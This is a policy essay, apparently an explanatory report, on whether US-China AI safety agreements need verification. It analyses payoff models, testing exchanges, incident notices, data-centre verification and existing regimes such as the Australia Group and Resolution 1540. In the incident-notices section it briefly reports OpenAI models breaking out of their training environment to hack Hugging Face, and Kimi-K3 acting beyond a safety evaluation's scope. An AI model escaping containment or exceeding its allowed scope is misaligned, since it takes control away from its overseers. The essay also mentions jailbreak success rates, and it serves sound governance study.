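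States also have less reason to lie. A state that leaves its own industry unguarded loses 20 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by tricking the rival into guarding. A state that does guard wants its rival to know, which makes its statements about its own safeguards easier to believe than statements about hidden missiles. This holds only if the two states care only about misuse. If Beijing also wants American companies burdened with rules, it again has a reason to make a false promise.

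A government can also change its rival's calculation through reassurance. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that reassuring Beijing about American intentions could give Chinese leaders "more breathing room" to take precautions with AI. In the example, a leadership that does not feel threatened thinks it has less to lose by guarding, so it needs less confidence that the other side is doing the same.

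An understanding between Washington and Beijing is worth less as more countries develop dangerous models. If a third state also has a capable AI industry, a state's own safeguards do no good unless both of the others guard too. If it gives each of them the same, independent chance of guarding, that chance must exceed about 0.55 at a cost of 6 for guarding to be worthwhile, since 0.55 squared is roughly 0.3. At a cost of 14, it must exceed about 0.84.

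Real misuse probably fits both pictures to some extent. Many criminals use AI for routine hacking, and they tend to use whatever is available, so each careless company adds some damage. A small group planning a biological attack has time to look for the most permissive model and DNA supplier, so the risk of such an attack depends more on the least careful companies.

### What the two governments could agree on

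Together, the proposals form a package with five parts: common categories of threat, methods of testing, notices about incidents, rules on access to dangerous tools, and DNA screening. No single proposal develops all five, and MacCarthy and Schonander would probably think it too early to seek agreement on the last two. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, distinguishes between contingent and demonstrated cooperation. Contingent cooperation, as in arms control, works only if both sides act together. In demonstrated cooperation, each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has done it. The package can work without inspection to the extent that its parts involve demonstrated cooperation.

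Common categories of threat are the easiest thing to agree on without verification, because there is almost nothing to breach. If the United States and China agree to list help with making a pathogen as a threat, the list is public and either government can use it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, calls for a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supports exchanges on high-risk issues, but says that China would not accept frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat civilian AI and open-source models as security matters. A short list is thus more likely to last than a long one. Even a short list can hide a disagreement, since Chinese regulators have long understood AI safety largely as control of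 politically sensitive content, though Knight and Singer think this is changing.

Exchanges of testing methods can work without verification for a different reason. Each exchange is small and immediate, and the recipient keeps the method even if the talks later collapse. If the Chinese send nothing useful in return, the Americans can stop after giving away one method. Whether either side would keep a promise to run the tests depends on how much time and money it takes to run them and fix the problems they reveal.

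An incident notice is worth sending if the other side would find out anyway, because the sender can explain itself first. After a break-in, the other side probably would find out. Recent incidents have given both countries reason to think about this. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several cases from the summer of 2026, including one in which OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked the model platform Hugging Face. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation.

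The sender has much less reason to report an incident that the other side would never discover. Reporting a near miss, such as a company catching a customer trying to design a toxin, would be very useful to the other country's companies but embarrassing for the sender. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would share limited information and could begin with incidents that are already public. This is a modest step, but a government could take it immediately. Even with better reporting, however, notices come after the event. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that the two countries should therefore talk next about what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

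Access rules limit who may use the most dangerous tools, such as models that are very good at finding software flaws or that can design viral vectors. The US and Chinese governments are already moving toward such rules out of fear of each other. In July 2026 Washington was restricting Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, to approved American users. China is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*. Outsiders can easily detect a breach if a company publishes a model's weights, but they can't so easily see how carefully it checks the users it approves. And since each government restricts access mainly to keep the other out, the rules may do less to stop misuse by domestic criminals or users in third countries.

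ChinaTalk considers DNA screening the best example of demonstrated cooperation. The cost falls mainly on DNA suppliers and hardly affects AI developers, so neither government has to worry much about the AI race. Neither wants a pandemic to start on its territory. Firms with about 80 per cent of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily, and a legal requirement would help them, because competitors who skip the checks can currently undercut them. Each government could report how many orders its suppliers screen in a year. Nothing would stop it from inflating the figure, but it would gain little and would still be exposed to whatever its suppliers let through.

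### The military exemption

A government could require safeguards on every public model and keep an unguarded version for its army and intelligence services. This is technically easy. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology, as MacCarthy and Schonander describe.

Exempting the armed forces does not change the results in the payoff examples, provided that the unguarded version does not leak, because the losses come from criminals and terrorists, who use whatever version they can get. Supporters of cooperation without verification can therefore let each state exempt its armed forces openly, so that no one has to check whether it has done so secretly. This is a fair answer, but it narrows the agreement and leaves each government as afraid of the other's military as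 before. The agreement might even make matters worse if politicians presented it as a general agreement on dangerous AI.

Leaks are a worry in cyber security, where some exempt users are not soldiers. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made Chinese specialists worry about China's defences and feel a new urgency to build their own offensive tools. Private contractors are part of that effort. The security company 360, for instance, has been exploring how to use AI to find and exploit software flaws. If Beijing wants such firms to have unguarded models, it has to exempt them too. A longer list of exempt users makes leaks more likely and makes it harder for outsiders to tell a deliberate exemption from a careless one.

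The exemption is harder to defend in biology. Scientists working on defences against biological weapons may need answers that a safeguard would block, so some exemption is reasonable. But a military laboratory could use the same answers to make a weapon, and no one could tell from the safeguards on public models whether it was doing so.

The argument from self-interest mostly fails when a government promises to restrain its own military use of AI. Trump and Xi reached an understanding of this type in Shenzhen, on human involvement in major military decisions. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

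### Companies that skimp

The payoff examples treat each state as a single decision-maker, but companies install the safeguards. A company pays for them and suffers only a small part of the harm if they are missing. If guarding costs 6 and prevents a loss of 10 spread over a whole country, the government will want the safeguards but the company may well not. Safeguards can also drive customers away. Knight and Singer point out that current safeguards block too many legitimate requests, including some from cybersecurity researchers and biodefence scientists, and still fail to stop skilled attackers. ChinaTalk's writer complained that the automatic switch to a weaker model made an article on DNA screening more annoying to research.

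Some companies do skimp on safeguards, or at least did. Knight and Singer cite American government research on R1-0528, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. It gave harmful responses 94 per cent of the time when researchers used standard ways of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models.

Neither China nor the United States yet fully supervises its AI companies, which weakens the usual reply that a government can inspect its own companies even if it will not let foreigners in. China already requires companies to register their models and submit them to tests, as Sheehan describes, although it first built the system to control what AI says online. In the United States, the review of new models before release remains formally voluntary, though the German Marshall Fund's Dylan Welch calls it only "nominally" so. Asia Society finds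 that the American process is incomplete and that several agencies are competing to run it, while Beijing has no evaluator with clear authority over the risks of the most advanced models. If either government vouched for its companies now, its rival might reasonably doubt its competence even while accepting its good faith.

Competition between the two countries adds a difficulty that domestic inspection cannot solve. Suppose that safeguards cost a state 6, and that a state guarding alone loses another 8 in business because customers move to the rival's less restricted models. As in the earlier example, each unguarded industry causes each state a loss of 10. If the rival guards, a state loses 6 by guarding and 10 by not guarding, so guarding is still better. If the rival does not guard, the state loses 10 + 6 + 8 = 24 by guarding and 20 by not guarding, so its best choice now depends on what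 the rival does. If it thinks the rival will guard with probability *p*, its expected loss is 24 − 18*p* from guarding and 20 − 10*p* from not guarding, so it guards only if *p* is above 0.5.

Cooperation is harder to sustain if the careless state picks up the business that the careful one loses. The careless state's loss then falls from 10 to 2, which is less than the 6 it would lose if both guarded. The break-even point is a gain of 4. Above that, each state again prefers to be the careless one, and a promise without verification is unlikely to last.

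Some safeguards put off far more customers than others. Very few people need a language model's help with a dangerous pathogen, so a company that refuses such requests loses little business. Restricting help with cyber security could lose it more, since programmers look for flaws in their own software every day and can easily switch to a model that helps them.

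## The case for verification first

Many safety measures take a developer more time, or lose it more business, than having its models refuse to discuss pathogens. People who want verification first think the most valuable agreements would cover these more burdensome measures. They argue that when nobody can check a promise, a government benefits from breaking it while the other side keeps it and is falsely reassured.

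### Rewarding the cheat, lulling the honest party

Two governments that would each gain by cheating today may still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other many more times, because a government that cheats loses the other's cooperation later. This threat works only if the other side notices the cheating. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that an agreement whose breaches nobody can detect will probably do little to change how states behave. The sooner a government detects a breach, the less its rival gains before it responds, so quick detection can sustain cooperation even between impatient leaders.

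Fear of being the only country to restrain itself already affects domestic rules. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to be retreating from stricter AI regulation to avoid falling behind each other. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by the blogger tomsmilton, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, giving a similar reason for not slowing down. He said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with adversaries who are building the same technology. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need.

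Sceptics of arms control worry that agreements create false comfort. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The usual example of a violation is the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. If the same thing happened with AI, a government that believed its rival was running the promised tests might spend less on its own defences. The officials who negotiated the agreement would also have a reason to explain away signs that it was failing.

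This danger is real but easy to overstate. Governments can still spy on each other, and a government that knows it can't check a promise may not rely on it much.

Verification can also help a government that keeps its word, because the government otherwise has no good way to prove that it does. Harack and colleagues point out that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. New ways of checking missiles also helped make possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

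### What two proposals would verify

Harack and colleagues estimate how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
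| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described belongs in the first row, so even verification specialists think states could manage it now. Rules for developers mostly belong in the fifth row.

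For data centres, Harack and colleagues propose a way for inspectors to check a company's work without reading it. While the company trains a model, trusted hardware converts the data into short strings called cryptographic commitments, which identify the data without revealing it. The company later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. If the data matches the strings, the inspectors know it is the original and not a cleaned-up substitute. Computers in the neutral centre then run the inspectors' secret tests, and only the results leave the building.

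One version of this plan uses security features that some leading chips already have, and the other uses new devices in the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might build the network devices in as little as several months, but that a robust system would take a few years and real political will. In April, Harack (2026) still argued in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible while letting states and firms keep their secrets.

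Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would verify much more. They want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task, because they think it could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty therefore bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, a little less than DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present. Smaller runs need no permission.

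The treaty also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to find and register these chips, and must update the register every 90 days. The two limits support each other because even at full speed, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the banned level.

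Counting operations works less well as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a training run just under the banned level would achieve in three years what takes 27 times as much computation today. They would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, and check on the researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the necessary skills.

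Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Each country would have to show the other's inspectors its training code and data, which are among the things both most want to protect. The treaty would also do little about people who misuse existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ban's threshold and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now stop people from running the published models.

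### Six ways to check a developer

Baker and colleagues work out in more detail how each of their six sources of evidence could be used to check a developer's compliance without revealing its weights.

Security features in AI chips could reveal the most. A chip with "secure boot" runs only approved system software, which can sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. A related feature, confidential computing, lets inspectors run an agreed test on a model without being able to copy it. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted such an evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But these features have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and a competitor's versions. Inspectors would also have to trust chips that a rival houses and may have designed. If current chips proved too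 insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps record a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors can compare with the job the owner declared. In principle, this could show that a data centre trained the declared model and ran no other large jobs. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips, and researchers do not yet have a complete method for confirming a job from its traffic.

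Power or temperature sensors reveal less about a model, but engineers could add them to existing data centres. They show roughly how much work the chips did, and inspectors can check whether the declared jobs account for it. To find out whether those jobs are genuine, inspectors would repeat random parts of them on chips they trust. A dishonest owner might still be able to fake a record that passes. The measurements are also imprecise, so a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

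Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner. Inspectors would confidentially show employees some of their employer's claims and ask whether they were true. They would also meet the employees regularly in person, so that the employer could not easily silence them. Interviews might catch employees who intend to lie if their stories do not match. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other government's consent.

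These human methods benefit from the number of people who work on AI projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. But a government could give forbidden work to a small group that it watches closely, and fewer people will need to know about such work as AI takes over more of the engineering. Chinese engineers also seem unlikely to speak freely to American inspectors, or American engineers to Chinese inspectors.

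Having many verification methods does not help if they all leave the same gap, because a cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres. A careful cheat would hide a data centre and be caught about 30 per cent of the time.

The scheme applies to work that takes thousands of chips and several months. It could show that a developer tested a new model before releasing it widely, but it would do little about criminals who run an open-weight model on a few rented chips.

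### When inspection exposes too much

Even if a verification method works, a government may refuse to submit to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states spend heavily on weapons, even when agreements to limit them could leave everyone better off, because inspections have to reveal enough to reassure one side without making the other easier to attack. Sometimes no inspection can do both.

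In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections in Iraq because it thought the United States would use the information to overthrow him, not because it had weapons to hide. Other governments therefore never became confident that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and their doubt contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain similarly resisted inspections that would have shown how weak its forces were. The most successful agreements of that period limited large warships, which spies could count. American and Soviet leaders also mostly limited weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

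Coe and Vaynman also derive a condition for a deal to hold without inspections. Suppose a state that secretly starts a weapons programme has a chance *s* of completing it in a given period. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side's spies detect the attempt with probability *d*. The deal gives the state a benefit *B*, which it loses if its cheating comes to light. The programme costs *k*, and having the weapon is worth *G* more to it than being without both the weapon and the deal. Leaving aside the lower value that people place on the future, the deal can hold if

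(*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*) × *B* ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*.

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the invented values *s* = 0.1, *B* = 10 and *k* = 1, if *G* is 40, the deal holds as long as the spies have at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If *G* is 80, they need a 67 per cent chance. If *G* is above 110, even certain detection would not be enough, because the state would have too little to lose.

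If *G* is 10 or less, the state gains nothing by cheating, even if nobody is watching. Coe and Vaynman set this case aside as uninteresting because no deal is needed. But misuse safeguards that a government wants for its own protection fall into this case, so the trade-off matters much less for them than for weapons.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use and how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, a close look reveals a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology is confined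 to a few kinds of facility, so states have been able to accept intensive inspections. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as cyber weapons and drones, fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where agreements almost never emerged.

Limits on general-purpose AI models are probably hard to verify, because the same model can find software flaws for a bank or an intelligence agency, and its answers to a vaccine researcher might also help someone make a weapon. The data centres where such models are trained are a better prospect for verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places them somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and recognise, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may make beer or a biological agent.

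Daley thinks solving one problem can make another worse. Better analysis helps inspectors detect a forbidden training run, but it also lets them infer more from the data they collect, such as how fast a rival could expand its computing power or where its bottlenecks are. The rival has to consider what future AI could infer from the same records, so it provides less data. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home cite the doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the original fear of spying.

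Daley compares this with the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. No scientist could say which number was right, since it depended on how much doubt each government would tolerate. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. But Daley's cycle is not inevitable. Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they thought these would expose little.

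### High compliance and shallow promises

States usually keep to their treaties without much threat of punishment, but this may be because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), replying to scholars who had concluded from states' high compliance that enforcement matters little. Their argument is also a reason to distrust the compliance record as evidence for unverified agreements, though supporters of such agreements might cite it.

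An agreement's depth can be measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States usually gain more by breaking a deeper agreement, so deterring violations takes a larger punishment. Good compliance with shallow agreements is therefore poor evidence that deep ones would survive without enforcement, or without the verification that enforcement depends on. The 2024 American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, for example, may have almost no depth even if both states comply with it perfectly.

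This is a serious objection to the example in which each state guards its AI industry whatever its rival does, since a promise to guard would then change nothing. It has less force against an exchange of methods. If an American laboratory learns from a Chinese test that its model helps with some dangerous procedure and then fixes the model, the exchange has made a difference without anyone promising anything. Such an exchange should be judged by whether it led any developer to change a test or a safeguard, rather than by the number of meetings held or promises kept.

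### Where the argument holds

The case for verification first is strongest for agreements that limit capability, because the value of a permanent lead makes *G* very large and spies alone are unlikely to be enough. These are also the agreements inspectors could check most easily.

States face the same temptation to cheat when an agreement covers their own biological or cyber weapons programmes. But the evidence may be in an ordinary laboratory or server, where inspectors would also see many unrelated secrets. If governments insist on verification first, they may get no agreement. Whether an unverified ban is better than nothing then depends on how much it restrains honest states and how much they relax their precautions because of it.

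The argument mostly fails for misuse by non-state actors when the safeguard requires little sacrifice, but it becomes more persuasive as safeguards begin to mean losing customers or military advantage. If China promised to stop publishing the weights of its most capable models, for example, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Chinese companies were quietly giving the same weights to favoured customers.

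A party that receives a safety test may want to know that it is genuine, but only a promise to run tests before every release needs verification. Black-box tests can reveal a weak safeguard in a public model, but they can't show what the developer did before release or what it runs in private. Inspecting test records might be enough to verify the promise, and would expose far less than access to the weights.

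### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of modest exchange can reasonably reply that verification needs groundwork, because inspectors and the people they inspect need common terms, agreed tests and some experience of each other. From the 1970s, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent about two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later used its work in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley cites this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, but adds that there will not be two decades to do the same for AI. Scher and colleagues would also begin with confidence-building and transparency before moving to their full treaty.

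Advocates of verification first reply that a first step can take the place of the next one. The 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, and with them much of the fallout that had alarmed the public. It probably also reduced the pressure for a complete ban. The superpowers went on testing underground for decades, and a treaty banning all tests was not ready until 1996. A US-China dialogue on AI could have the same effect if each meeting let leaders say they were dealing with the problem.

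The test ban supports both sides, since the joint work took place during those decades. Some of the contact was about verification itself, which seems to be what mattered. It also helps to have methods ready in advance. Vaynman's new book argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Such openings are hard to predict and may not last long enough to invent an inspection system.

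The two countries could therefore exchange safety methods and start testing verification tools now. They could practise on open-weight models, whose weights are already public. Engineers from both sides could try to run a confidential evaluation of one, and then try to break its protections. Neither government appears to have proposed this.

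## The case for allies only and the case for rules for all states

Supporters of modest exchange and supporters of verification both want Washington and Beijing to deal with each other, though they disagree about what the two governments should promise. Some American officials and AI executives would rather rely on the US lead in AI, national law and cooperation among allies. China and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, want rules for every state, since an attacker in one country can use a model from another and buy laboratory supplies from a third.

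### A lead, national law and a coalition

The most detailed plan for a coalition comes from Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would begin with national law. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation to an independent tester, who would check for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

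A coalition of democracies would then coordinate these rules. Its members would adopt compatible tests, and their police and intelligence services would work together to find terrorists and others trying to build biological weapons with AI. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would gradually admit less like-minded countries that met its standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

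Allies can check each other more easily than rivals can. A government loses less if a friend learns its secrets, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is milder. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American companies' models, for example. A coalition could also punish a careless member by cutting off its chip supply, although Amodei does not discuss expulsion.

Bessent puts more weight on the lead itself. "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," he told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported that he ranked this above worries about safety or jobs. Bessent also said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. He evidently sees value in talks even with a lead, since he was preparing an exchange of testing methods with China by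 November.

A lead in AI helps most against cyber attacks. If an American model is the first able to find a certain kind of software flaw, its developer can let defenders use it before criminals have anything similar. Software companies can then send users a fix within days. Nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that quickly. Amodei himself notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. The argument for relying on a lead is therefore weakest for biological attacks, which could do the most harm.

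The partnerships Washington is building also differ from Amodei's coalition. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, spoke at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. He said that governments should see AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). At a G7 meeting the same month, the administration and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate AI standards, according to Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). Allies may therefore get common standards, but Washington is unlikely to press them for mandatory tests that it does not impose at home.

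### Do rivals use talks to slow the leader?

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), suspects that China might enter negotiations to hamper American progress. He says that in talks on conventional weapons, China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

An AI agreement could contain the same trick. It could require long safety tests only for models trained with more computation than any Chinese company could afford. The rule would apply to both countries but delay only American companies. Washington could similarly propose limits on open-weight models, which would mostly affect Chinese companies.

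This is a good reason to look closely at thresholds, but a weak reason not to exchange methods, which delays nobody's release. China's recent behaviour doesn't fit the charge very well either. Curi and Caputo reported that in September 2026, when the heads of American AI companies were calling for a slowdown, the Chinese foreign ministry pushed back and warned against "fear-mongering". A government that mainly wanted to slow the Americans down might have welcomed those calls. But Beijing may have feared that a slowdown would bind Chinese companies too, or preserve the American lead.

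Lewis thinks an AI agreement without China would have limited value, and that nothing will happen without the leaders of the major nuclear powers, so he does not conclude that the United States should deal only with its allies. He objects mainly to large meetings, because each additional participant makes agreement harder. He also considers a new AI agreement premature. Missile exporters could agree on limits for range and payload, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to set a lasting threshold of that kind. For now, he would amend existing non-proliferation agreements.

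### The Australia Group

The Australia Group, one of these existing arrangements, shows how a coalition can work without inspecting its members. It is an informal club of states that coordinate their controls on exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Fifteen states founded it in 1985, after a UN investigation into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that materials and equipment had come from Western countries. The group added biological weapons in 1991 and now has 42 member states and the European Union. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes how it works.

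Members agree on five lists, which cover chemical ingredients, chemical plant, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens. A company in a member state must ask its government for a licence before it exports a listed item, such as a large fermenter. The government considers whether the buyer might use the fermenter for weapons. If it refuses the licence, it tells the other members, which should consult it before they let their own companies make the same sale. The group calls this its "no undercut" policy. Members can also stop the export of an unlisted item if they suspect the buyer wants it for a weapon.

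The policy addresses the risk that a careless country will take business that a careful one turns away, which is also a problem for AI safeguards. It has no inspectors. A new member must show that it has effective export controls and penalties, and all existing members must accept it. Each government then makes its own licensing decisions, and members rely largely on the information they exchange to monitor one another.

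The group influences many countries outside it. Most countries that have recently introduced export controls use some version of its lists, often by adopting the European Union's list, which incorporates them. This shows that many governments find the lists useful, but not how many weapons programmes the controls have stopped, because a buyer who fails to get a licence in one country may find a supplier in another.

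Countries outside the Australia Group can formally declare that they follow its rules, and nobody verifies the declaration. Few countries have made one. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025, according to the group's annual statement (Australia Group, 2026). Brockmann suggests that some governments see this status as second-class membership, and that the group offers them little in return.

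Outsiders have two main objections. The first is that the members deliberate in secret and then write rules that affect everybody's trade. The second, made by developing countries, is that the controls deny them technology for peaceful purposes, although the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons promise cooperation in peaceful science. China, which is not a member, took up this second complaint in three resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted between 2021 and 2024. Many states read them as criticism of the Australia Group and similar clubs. No member of the group voted for any of them, but Kazakhstan, then the only outsider to have formally adopted the group's rules, voted for all three.

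The group's methods suit physical goods better than AI models. A customs officer can stop a fermenter at a port, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and export controls usually exempt publicly available information. The group also decides by consensus and meets at most twice a year. In June 2026 its members discussed AI and, according to their statement, "noted both its benefits and risks". The members could more easily control the equipment someone would need to act on a model's advice.

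### Rules for every state

China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In a statement from China's World AI Conference in July 2026, the chair called for closer cooperation on AI governance and highlighted open-source development, MLex reported in *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

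This position suits China. The votes on peaceful technology showed that China can win wide support in the General Assembly, and its companies benefit when other countries build on their open models. Supporting UN oversight also requires little of Beijing as long as the UN has no binding rules. But people who distrust China's motives still have to answer the argument that attackers can exploit weak safeguards in any country.

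The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise research on the technology's risks and benefits, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss policy. Neither can make binding rules, and both have to leave out military AI, but they might still help with misuse. If the panel described how much current models help an inexperienced person make a pathogen, governments without their own testing institute could rely on its findings.

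In September 2026, Guterres told the General Assembly that countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks, and he called for a multilateral framework to manage them. In the same debate, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). That week his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that countries should make their own rules and that he saw no reason to restrict AI through new global structures, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

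### What specialists from rival countries proposed

Specialists have agreed on more than their governments have. INHR, a non-profit with a branch in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, run a dialogue between American, Chinese and other participants. It deals mainly with military AI, but in 2024 it added a working group on AI and biology. The group consulted experts in Shanghai and at Biological Weapons Convention meetings in Geneva, where the organisers put forward INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). The endorsers include university centres in Tianjin, Baltimore and St Petersburg, and a military think tank in India.

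Of INHR's 20 recommendations, 16 concern what governments should do at home. INHR says they should require regular tests for the most dangerous biological abilities, both in general-purpose models and in specialised tools, and decide what happens when a model is found to have one. They should be able to run these tests themselves, using harmless substitutes so that nobody makes a dangerous organism to prove that a model's advice works. INHR also wants governments to test models together with the robots and software people use with them, because a combination may be dangerous even if each part looks safe.

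The other four recommendations concern international cooperation, and none involves inspecting another country. States should share information about threats, explore possible agreements and find a way to give the Convention's members expert advice on AI. Each state should also name an official contact for questions about AI and biology, which the US-China incident channel still seems to lack.

Many of the recommendations are cautious. INHR asks governments to "consider" when it might be appropriate to regulate open models, for example by limiting access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. A government could follow this recommendation without regulating anything. Still, Chinese organisations endorsed a text that raises the possibility, even though some Chinese scholars object to treating open models as a security matter. This suggests that a narrow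 limit on biological tools might be easier to negotiate than a general one on open weights.

### Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires every state to stop non-state actors from getting weapons of mass destruction. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Decisions under that chapter can bind all UN members, including those without a seat on the Council.

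Resolution 1540 forbids governments to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires governments to "adopt and enforce appropriate laws" against attempts by non-state actors to obtain them (quoted in WorldECR, *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*, 2022). Governments must also track related materials, secure them physically, and control their export.

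A committee of the Council's members follows what states do, mainly by reading their reports. Each state sends an initial report on its laws and plans, and can add more later. The committee encourages states to write voluntary action plans and name an official as a point of contact. Its staff visit a country only by invitation, and made four visits to help with action plans in the year to October 2025, according to the chair of the 1540 Committee (2025). The table combines the chair's figures with those in Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, and Security Council Report's *Briefing on the Work of the 1540 Committee* (2026).

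| Step | States that have taken it, out of 193 |
|---|---|
| Initial report | 185 (96 per cent) |
| Point of contact | 157 (81 per cent) |
| Additional information, as of the 2022 review | 124 (64 per cent) |
| Voluntary action plan | 39 (20 per cent) |

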